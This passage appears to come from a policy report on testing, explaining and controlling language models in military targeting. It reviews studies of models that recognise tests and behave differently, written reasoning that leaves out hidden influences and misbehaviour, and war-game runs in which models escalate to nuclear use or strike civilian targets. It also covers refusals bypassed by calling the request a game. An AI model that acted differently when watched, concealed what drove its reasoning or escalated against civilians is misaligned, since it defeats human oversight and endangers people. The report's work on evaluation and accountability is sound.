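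Rounding can only change a token when two candidates are almost equally probable, so it wouldn't directly turn a clear "refer" into "nominate". But one changed word early in a model's working can lead to a different conclusion. Yuan, Li and colleagues (*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025) ran four models with sampling off on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On a small set of competition mathematics problems, one model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. On a set of 500 problems, it varied by about 1 point. A small test on one machine can therefore give a misleading score.

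Engineers can fix this. When the Thinking Machines researchers forced the processor to add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the improved version took 42 seconds to do a job that normally takes 26. Cooper and colleagues have since made the largest part of the calculation match exactly on three types of Nvidia processor, which would help a force that tests in a data centre and operates on different hardware.

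Turning off a model's random sampling lets an investigator reproduce an output after a bad strike, but it doesn't help anyone predict the output for a new report. The model will always give the same answer to "60 metres east of B7", but it might give a different one to "sixty metres east of B7". Testers have to try the second wording separately, and running the first 3,000 times would count as one trial. Turning off sampling can also make the model err more often on a given report. If it gives the wrong one-word answer in 60 runs out of 100 with sampling on, it will give that answer every time with sampling off.

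### Models that recognise tests

A test is also weaker evidence about real use if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best.

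This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked. It doesn't show whether they consider the possibility unasked or change their behaviour as a result. There is some evidence that they do consider it unasked. Li and colleagues cite a finding by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs in one set of experiments. They point out that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences.

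Checking a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests won't reliably show whether it has noticed that it is being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found that the internal activity of six open models differed between test prompts and ordinary conversations. Some of that difference may reflect style, because the test prompts came from standard benchmarks, which read quite unlike casual chat. But on a test of honesty, at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs contained no sign that the model had noticed the test. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge the alignment of one leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

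None of these experiments involved targeting software, and a model that copies distances into a form may not behave differently in a test. But staged reports from an exercise probably look tidier than real ones, and testing on more of them wouldn't remove the resulting bias. A better approach is to run the model on live reports, hide its outputs from the staff, and compare them with what analysts later establish. The model then has no staged reports to recognise, but someone still has to find the right answers.

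### What testing can establish

Testing works best on narrow tasks with known answers, such as filling in a form from an observer's report. This is the main technical argument for accrediting models one use at a time. If a model gets 60 of 3,000 forms wrong, its error rate on reports like those is between about 1.5 and 2.5 percent. Testers can also break the figure down by dialect, type of vehicle or length of report to find where the model does worst.

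A model with a modest error rate can be useful when a written rule handles the rest of the decision. In the four-rule gate example, about one of the 50 forbidden proposals submitted each day got through when the model got 2 percent of the distances wrong. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, one would get through every 20 days. Showing that the model achieves this lower rate would require it to read 3,000 reports about vehicles near protected sites without an error, which is a large but possible job.

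Testing can also support the comparison that advocates of fielding ask for. An experiment would need about 1,100 independent cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 4 wrong nominations in 100 to 2 in 100. Testing is good at ruling models out too, because a single nomination of a listed clinic disproves a supplier's claim that its model never nominates one.

### Who would do the testing

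A supplier wants a good test result, so it matters who else can check it. In the United States, Congress requires the Pentagon to have an Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services carry out most tests, and the office oversees those of major weapons systems.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in a memo dated 27 May, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require and that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 staff, 82 civilian and 12 military. The memo allows 30 civilians and 15 military personnel, which cuts the civilian staff by 63 percent. Military Times' *Hegseth directs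 reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) puts the overall cut at more than 50 percent. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

The test office's workload shrank as well. A letter from the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, reports that a list dated 31 July 2025 had 37 percent fewer programmes under the test office's oversight. One of those removed was the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is meant to take over part of the Black Hawk helicopter's role. Warren argues that the cuts will increase the risk to troops. Her office published another letter in August 2026 about a review of the test office by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress.

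These figures cover weapons testing in general and don't include a count of the people in the department who can test a language model. Software that only advises may not have been on the office's list. As a rough guide to scale, though, preparing the 30,000 reports in the example above, at one hour each, would take a third of the office's 45 people a whole year.

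## Whether a model's stated reasons can be checked

Tests can estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but after a bad strike an investigator needs to know why that mistake happened. Language models will give reasons if asked. Suppliers and researchers offer other kinds of explanation, including links to sources, estimates of which parts of the input mattered, and tools for studying the network's internal activity. Whether any of these makes an opaque output reviewable depends on what a review has to find out, as the investigations of an American drone strike in Kabul in 2021 illustrate.

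### What the Kabul investigators could reconstruct

On 29 August 2021, an American missile hit a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and killed ten civilians, including seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 American service members at the airport. In the 36 hours before the strike, the team behind it received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, according to a briefing by U.S. Central Command (2021). Many mentioned a white Corolla.

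According to the briefing, a white Corolla stopped at 8:52 in the morning at a compound that the team associated with ISIS-K. Two men got out and collected a bag. Drones followed the car for eight hours, and in the afternoon the team watched several men load the boot with water cans, which it mistook for explosives, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, and the missile hit it two minutes later. The investigators concluded that the fireball, which had seemed to confirm that the car held explosives, probably came from a propane tank.

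Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led another review. His team had the same data and intelligence as the people who conducted the strike, as well as their communications, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the operation.

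Said could identify the step that had probably failed. He thought that the intelligence about an attack was sound, but that the team had wrongly inferred that it referred to this house and this car. Confirmation bias then made ordinary events look suspicious. For example, the airport bomber had used a computer bag, and the team saw someone hand one over. Said also found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound whom nobody had noticed. He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information, and better checks for civilians.

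Records made at the time were essential because later statements were unreliable. Officials first claimed to have no indications of civilian deaths. But according to Truthout, parts of Central Command's investigation obtained by *The New York Times* show that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and had assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead.

To review a model's recommendation in the same way, an investigator would have to find out what information the model received and where it drew a wrong conclusion from it.

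### Cited sources

Software can link each statement in a summary to the report it came from. An analyst can then check the statement without knowing anything about neural networks. If the model describes building B7 as a disused warehouse but the linked database entry lists it as a clinic, anyone who follows the link will see the mistake.

The link doesn't show that the model relied on that source, or which other reports it ignored. It also wouldn't have exposed the mistake in Kabul. A model could have written that ISIS-K planned to use a white Corolla, with a link to genuine intelligence, and that a white Corolla had visited the compound, with a link to genuine video. Both statements would have passed the check. The mistake was to assume they were about the same car, and Said told reporters that the military never tracked the one in the intelligence.

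Links also help only if people open them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites studies of people searching for information with language models. Explanations and links made participants less likely to rely too heavily on the model, but few inspected the sources.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. It looks like the accounts the Kabul investigators got from their interviews. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say that for a chain of thought to be a faithful account of how the model reached its answer, the steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, and the account must include every important influence. They also want the steps to be logically sound.

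Suppose a model writes that a pickup has a gun and is far from any protected site, and nominates it as a target. If a reviewer changes "far from" to "close to" in the stated reasoning and the model still nominates the pickup, that step probably had little effect on the decision. Or suppose the prompt included a colonel's remark that the pickup was obviously hostile, and the model would have answered "refer" without it. The stated reasoning then leaves out the real cause of the nomination, even if it sounds sensible.

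Researchers test for omissions of this kind by planting an influence and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave two models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, worked examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as option B. The models then often chose that option on new questions where it was wrong. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent and that the explanations never mentioned the pattern. The models produced detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

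Those models are old, and developers have since trained models specifically to reason at length. Anthropic tested two of these in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As Young (2026) describes the design in *Lie to Me*, the researchers added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science, such as suggestions from the user or hints in the question's metadata. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its stated reasoning acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 percent. The unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a reviewer shouldn't take detail as a sign of honesty. Further training that rewarded correct answers helped a little, but the improvement levelled off.

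Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of 41,832 runs, and the models acknowledged this in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of those cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. When the hint was the user's suggestion, the average acknowledgment rate was 53.9 percent, which is worrying for a headquarters where a commander's opinion may well be in the prompt.

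Young also found, in a count based on keywords, that about 87.5 percent of the workings acknowledged the hint, but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers did. An analyst who sees only the answer and its short justification may therefore miss an influence that the working would have revealed.

These percentages are rough. Young's figures come from a single-author preprint, in which different ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers' warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. But a model that mentions every planted hint may still leave out other things that affected its answer.

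Part of the problem may be that a language model carries out many calculations in parallel, whereas its written account is a single sequence of steps. Researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

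*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the right answer. A model planning fuel for a 40-vehicle convoy may have to write down the intermediate totals. But it can probably classify a one-line report about a pickup without writing out any reasoning, so the reasons it gives there deserve less trust. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

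A model's written reasoning can still help a reviewer find mistakes even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its output. If it gives the distance to the clinic as 600 metres and the observer wrote 60, she has found an error that may explain the output. But if she finds no errors, she can't conclude that the recommendation was sound. Barez and colleagues worry that researchers often draw that conclusion. They used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about written reasoning, and estimate that 21.7 percent depend on the reasoning being a true account of how the model works. Among papers on autonomous robots, 14 out of 37 did.

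The stated reasons of newer models may be harder to check. OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (September 2026) that the "monitorability" of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was lower than that of the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, Astra could sometimes misbehave without revealing it in its written reasoning. OpenAI considers Astra the better-behaved model overall, but says the results underline the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

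Astra also uses a design called a looped transformer, which can pass its internal results through the same layers several times before writing anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, though they didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. If an armed force built its review procedure around written reasoning, the procedure could stop working with its supplier's next model.

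### Estimating which inputs mattered

Attribution methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output, without relying on the model's own account. One simple way is to remove a phrase and run the model again. Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gives "nominate" a probability of 0.31 for the full report about the pickup. Without "with mounted gun" the probability falls to 0.04, but without "60 metres east of building B7" it only falls to 0.30. The distance to the clinic therefore seems to have almost no effect on the output.

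She doesn't know why, though. The model may not have connected B7 with the no-strike list, or it may have connected them but given that little weight. The test can also mislead her. If the prompt mentions the clinic in two places, removing either mention may change nothing, even though removing both would. Cutting a phrase may also make the report so odd that the model reacts to the oddness. Barez and colleagues raise the same objection to experiments that delete steps from a model's reasoning.

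Another approach is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the opaque one. The surrogate might be a short decision tree that anyone can read. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, stresses that surrogates are only approximations and cites scholars who say they provide an "ersatz understanding". If a surrogate agrees with the original in 95 cases out of 100, it may give a fair picture of how the model generally behaves. But an investigation is about a single case, and a case unusual enough to end in a mistaken strike could easily be among the five where the two models disagree.

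### Looking inside the network

Some researchers study the network's internal activity directly. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns some of that activity into words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer $\ell$ it represents each token $t$ as a long list of numbers, $h_{\ell,t}$. The lens measures how a small change in those numbers would change the final layer, from which the model's next word comes:

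$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The average covers the current position and all later ones ($t' \geq t$) in 1,000 sample texts. Applying $J_\ell$ to the activity in a particular case gives a ranked list of words that this activity tends to make the model say, now or later.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers "8" without writing "spider", but the lens shows "spider" partway through the processing. When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". This is stronger evidence of how Claude reached its answer than written reasoning can provide, because changing an intermediate step changed the answer to match.

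The lens could also help with models that recognise when they are being tested. In one staged scenario, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns corresponding to those words, the model sometimes behaved badly where it previously hadn't.

The main difficulty with using the lens to review targeting software is that it leaves so much out. Gurnee and colleagues call it approximate and incomplete, and in its basic form it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed the most active of these patterns, the model could hardly do multi-step reasoning, but it still answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. Reading a distance from an observer's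 report and choosing between "refer" and "nominate" are much like the tasks the model could still do. The lens might therefore show nothing useful about the step an investigator wanted to examine. The investigator would also need access to the network's internals, which a supplier may refuse.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An incomplete explanation of the model could still be useful if it helped analysts reject bad recommendations, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. Measures that push people to think before accepting an answer made them rely on the model less overall, but no better at knowing when to rely on it. The paper also cites an argument that explanations rarely make a person and a model more accurate together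 than either alone, because most explanations don't help people check the answer.

An explanation can improve analysts' overall accuracy while making dangerous errors more common. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and analysts accept 80 percent of the right ones and 40 percent of the wrong ones. Adding an explanation raises these rates to 90 and 60 percent. The analysts now handle 890 recommendations correctly instead of 796, which would look like a success in a trial report, but they also accept 12 wrong recommendations instead of 8.

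Some kinds of explanation work better. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites studies in which telling people how uncertain a model was helped them notice unreliable advice, and others suggesting that pointing out inconsistencies in its output can reduce overreliance. For the pickup, the system might display the observer's sentence next to the completed form and highlight the two distances if they differ. An analyst could check that in seconds, much faster than checking a page of reasoning. The War on the Rocks contributor points out that questioning the machine's reasoning can use up the time the system was supposed to save.

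### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin, an American computer scientist, argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, rather than trying to explain opaque ones after the fact. An interpretable model can still learn from data. For example, a computer could study past cases and produce a table that gives a vehicle four points for a mounted weapon, two for travelling with known military vehicles, and minus five for being close to a protected site. Any vehicle that scored five or more would be referred to an analyst. The table is the whole model, so a lawyer could read exactly how it scores a vehicle and object to the points the computer chose.

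One reply is that readable models may be less accurate. Barez and colleagues describe this trade-off in language models. Researchers have trained networks in which most weights are zero, which makes it easier to find the part responsible for a given behaviour. But these networks perform worse for their size, and one large enough to match an ordinary model is currently impractical to build.

The other reply is that a points table, like written rules, can't interpret an intercepted message. A method Young describes has a similar limit. In it, a language model translates a question into a computer program, and the program works out the answer. The program is a faithful explanation of that last stage, but the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into a program.

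Both replies are strongest for the step that interprets language. In a hybrid system, a points table could take over once the form is complete, and testers can measure how much accuracy the system loses as a result. If a reader can see that "60" is the right value to take from "60 metres east of B7", it matters less that nobody can explain how the model got it.

### Records for a model's recommendation

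A force that wants to investigate a model's recommendation as thoroughly as Said investigated the Kabul strike would have to keep the prompt, the model version, the settings and a copy of every document the system retrieved. The copies must show the documents as they stood at that moment, since someone may correct the database entry the next day. The force should also keep the model's full working, its final answer, and the candidates that the system ranked lower or never displayed. It would also need a record of the people involved, including what the analyst had on her screen, which links she opened, what she changed and what she told the commander.

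With these records, an investigator could test whether a particular detail affected a model's recommendation, which is a real advantage over relying on people. After the Kabul strike, Said couldn't put the same team back in the same room, remove the computer bag from the video and see whether they would still have approved the strike. If a model had recommended it, an investigator could run the model 1,000 times with the bag in the input and 1,000 times without it. The force would have to use the same version and settings, and control for rounding. If the model recommended the strike in 900 runs with the bag and only 200 without it, the investigator would have good evidence that the bag mattered.

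But she still wouldn't know how the model had interpreted the bag. It might have connected the bag with the airport bombing, or it might have treated any handover between two men as suspicious, and each problem would need a different remedy. She could ask the model, but it would generate a new answer from the record, and that answer could also leave out the real cause. Said could at least ask 22 participants what they had thought and compare their answers with their messages from that day.

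Developers could make up for some of this by having the software record important inferences separately. In Kabul, the decisive inference was that the car on the video was the car described in the intelligence. A hybrid system could block the nomination until someone recorded that inference, the evidence for it and the name of the person who accepted it. On 29 August, the recorded evidence would have been that the car was a white Corolla and had stopped at the compound.

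## How language models behave in simulated crises and targeting tasks

Researchers test language models by putting them in charge of an invented country or air campaign, changing the instructions or settings, and counting how often they choose force. An investigator can do much the same after a bad strike, rerunning the model with one detail changed to see whether that detail affected the recommendation.

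These experiments are about controllability, the degree to which operators can set, limit and correct what a system does. Commanders can't edit a model's weights, but their staff can write "avoid escalation" in the prompt or lower the model's temperature setting. If such measures reliably change what a model recommends, the case for fielding it under human command is much stronger. They worked well in some experiments, but in others a deadline or a single extra sentence changed the recommendations just as much.

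### The first escalation games

Several later studies build on a game that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes. One model plays eight invented countries for 14 days, and each country picks its actions from a menu of 27. Every action has an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral world, an invasion and a cyberattack. All of them escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the escalations. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model whose developer hadn't trained it further on people's ratings of its answers.

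*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two more studies from 2024. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario shifted the models' answers. Shrivastava and colleagues found that a model's decision in a military crisis could change when they reworded the prompt or reran it unchanged. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so these results are weak evidence of how current models behave.

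### Asking for restraint

Elbaum and Panter replayed the neutral version of the game to test whether a user with no technical training could make it less violent. They used Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training, because they expected it to be hard to restrain. They tried lower temperatures, and they tried adding fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One addition summarised research on escalation, another told the model to write private thoughts on balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others, and a third asked for private thoughts on de-escalation. They ran ten games with each version.

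| Version | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, original prompt | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | −38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | −48% |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | −8% |
| Thoughts on risk added | 4.61 | −28% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation added | 2.76 | −57% |

The countries took about six nuclear actions over the ten games in the original version and none with the de-escalation prompt. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

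Changing only the prompt reduced escalation a lot, although general advice about escalation barely helped and a direct request was needed. Even with the best prompt, the countries still escalated, reaching an average score of 6.5 on the last day, compared with 11.1 in the original version. The game didn't measure whether a country achieved its objectives, so a model that did nothing for 14 days would have scored very well.

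The temperature result may not hold in other situations. The violent actions in this game were mostly unlikely choices, so a low temperature made them rarer. If a model's most likely answer to a report is "nominate", a low temperature will produce more nominations.

### What a deadline can do

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline.

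At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The models could choose from eight kinds of concession, but none ever did, even when losing badly. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and attacks.

The deadline had the greatest effect on GPT-5.2. In open-ended games, it lost every game against the other models and used nuclear weapons in only 17 percent of them. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 percent. In one of these, Gemini predicted on the final turn that GPT-5.2 would again refrain from using nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 attacked with them.

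In Payne's records, GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because of the game's accident rule, which occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

Payne suspects that training on human ratings gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that enough pressure can overcome, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this. The deadlines also came with particular scenarios, such as a regime fighting for survival, which may account for some of the change. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 the safest of the three. This matters for targeting because staff often have to decide before a mobile launcher drives away.

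### Why the results differ

Nobody could lose Elbaum and Panter's game, so restraint carried no penalty, whereas in Payne's game it led to defeat. Payne's scenarios also encouraged boldness. One included a warning to the leader of a rising power that the opportunity might not come again, and Claude cited that warning as a reason to press its advantage. The two results are compatible because the models responded strongly to the prompt in both games. Elbaum and Panter's prompt included a request for de-escalation, while Payne's gave the models something to win. Adding the de-escalation prompt to Payne's deadline games would test control better than either game does, because a real staff will often ask for both restraint and results.

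The studies also use different measures. An average score can fall by half while the worst games stay as bad as before. Payne's headline figure counts a game as nuclear if either side used a nuclear weapon at least once.

GPT-5.2 was also tested in two other experiments, which show how much the set-up matters. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied the country and the wording to make 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses. Each prompt was a single multiple-choice question. In a crisis, for example, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack.

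Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models one decision at the end of a contest over a resource. The model advises Alpha, the only side with nuclear weapons, against Beta. A launch wins the contest at once, and Beta can't retaliate. Touchent told the models that Alpha's leaders expect to win, and didn't mention civilians or ethics. Touchent used three versions, in which Alpha was losing, level or already winning, and ran each one 30 times per model in four languages.

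| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 faced | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, open-ended | A long game against a rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A shorter game it could lose on the last turn | Every game |
| Touchent | One decision in which launching guarantees a win | 93 to 100% of answers |

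Part of the difference comes from counting games instead of answers. If a model had a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, independently of the others, it would do so in about 35 percent of games that lasted 22 turns, the average for Payne's open-ended games. The 17 percent in those games is therefore consistent with the result from the single questions. But the deadline games averaged 11 turns, for which the same calculation gives only 20 percent, so the deadlines, or the stories that came with them, must have changed the models' choices. In Touchent's result, which is more extreme still, GPT-5.2 launched nearly every time, even when Alpha was already winning.

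### Small changes with large effects

Operators who try to control a model with a prompt also need to know what else in the prompt affects it. Jensen and colleagues told the models in the prompt that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but it didn't change significantly for the other five models.

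Naming a different country had a larger effect. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This may reflect differences in nuclear doctrine rather than bias. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers about China referred to its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, covering crises in general, found models most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. A force therefore shouldn't assume that a pattern found with one set of models and questions will hold for another.

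Asking exactly the same question again could also change the answer. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts but also recommended using a nuclear weapon most often, although in only 1.9 percent of its answers.

The language of a prompt can also affect whether a model launches. When Alpha was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of Touchent's English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 percent of runs in English, 13 percent in Japanese and 100 percent in French. In a separate test, Touchent kept the prompt in English, and Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. The same English prompt had produced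 launches in only 40 percent of runs without any instruction about reasoning, so the increase to 93 percent is worrying for anyone who relies on written reasoning as a safeguard.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, tested whether adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" to a prompt changed the answers of 20 more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model played a leader deciding whether to start a war and rated its willingness from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost each as high or low, which gives 32 combinations. Each model rated every combination ten times with the sentence and ten times without it, for a total of 12,800 ratings across all models.

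The sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and the average fell for every model. Civilian victims became the factor with the largest effect on 12 of the 20 models, whereas the chance of success had previously had the largest effect on 17. Most of this change came from a drop in the weight on success and domestic support. The average weight on civilian victims showed no clear change once Chupilkin had adjusted for the lower and narrower range of ratings.

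The result shows that an evaluator who announces the purpose of a test may measure different behaviour from what a military staff will get in use. It doesn't show that the models were deceiving anyone. The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so a model may have taken it as a hint about which answer the user wanted.

A force could respond by fixing the wording of its prompts. This would help, but it would fix only the template. The reports inserted into it change every day, and they might include a warning that a unit's survival is at stake or a quote from an angry colonel. The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Ten sentences that can each be present or absent make 1,024 versions of a prompt, and testing each version 30 times takes more than 30,000 runs.

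### Choosing unlawful targets

Most of these experiments are about starting or escalating wars, which is not what a targeting tool does. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapts the game by Rivera and colleagues to an air war. One model plays six countries for 14 turns, and each country takes up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of these actions are strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use targets such as railway stations and power plants, and civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 games, ten in each of three regions.

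All three models attacked civilian targets. Llama did so in about two-thirds of its games, GPT-4o in a third and Gemini in a sixth. Llama averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per game, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, though with 30 games each, only the gap between Llama and Gemini was statistically clear. The models also made about 15 to 17 strikes on dual-use targets per game. Drinkall assigned every civilian and dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on past incidents. The average number of expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have underestimated the harm.

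A game allows up to 252 actions, and choosing them all at random would produce about 42 civilian strikes. Even Llama made far fewer than that, so the models were avoiding civilian targets, but not reliably. Drinkall also warns that offering a menu in which half the actions were strikes may have encouraged aggression.

The menu labelled the hospital as a hospital, so the models weren't misreading a report. With a written rule, the program could have blocked all these strikes on civilian targets just by checking the label. It's much harder to write a rule for the strikes on dual-use targets, because whether it's lawful to bomb a railway station depends on its military use and on how many civilians would probably die.

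Some models look more law-abiding in other tests. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed and the legal limits marked by specialists in military law. It measured how often the models' recommendations stayed within those limits. The leading commercial models generally complied, but small models designed to run on equipment in the field broke the law nearly 70 percent of the time. Compressing a model to fit such equipment also made it perform much worse. A force that tests a large model in a data centre therefore can't assume that the compressed version in a vehicle will behave the same way.

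Telling the models to reason before answering reduced the violations in *WARBENCH*, but an instruction to reason in English more than doubled the launches in Touchent's experiment. The results probably differ because the *WARBENCH* scenarios contain legal problems to reason about, while Touchent's prompt describes a contest to win and doesn't mention the victims.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) cites a study by Mavi and colleagues as evidence that leading models can already recognise and reject openly unlawful requests. The researchers gave eight models 322 prompts that asked for help in breaking the laws of war, for instance by targeting civilians. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at explaining its refusals, giving detailed reasons 80 percent of the time.

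Those prompts asked for a crime outright, whereas in Drinkall's game the crime was one option among 30 during a war. How a request is presented seems to matter a great deal. Touchent found that several models refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same choice was a move in an academic game. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports similarly uneven refusals in November research by Vals AI, where almost all the commercial models would identify targets once told it was for a game.

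A model that refuses to discuss striking a hospital may also refuse to help a military lawyer work out whether fighters have taken over the building. If describing the task as a game is enough to get an answer, the refusal also gives little protection against deliberate misuse.

### What the simulations leave out

None of these experiments tested a system that an armed force uses. Developers replace models so quickly that the results usually apply to old ones, and even Chupilkin's panel, the most recent, doesn't include GPT-6 Astra. A military version may also differ in its training, instructions and access to documents. Jensen and colleagues say that any such system needs its own evaluation.

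The prompts are also artificial. Researchers tell a model in a few paragraphs that it leads a country, then make it choose from a list. A real adviser could ask for more information, consult an ally or suggest waiting. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their questions, the models chose it in 19 percent of the answers on escalation and more often on other topics. On arms control, where the original options were only yes or no, every model that chose "none of the above" proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

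In the games, the model's output becomes an action immediately, with no analyst, lawyer or commander in between. Military staff might quickly reject a proposal to bomb a refugee camp, but might not notice a slightly lower threshold for attacking railway stations. Most of the newer studies also lack results from people doing the same task, so they can't show whether a model is more dangerous than the staff it would advise.

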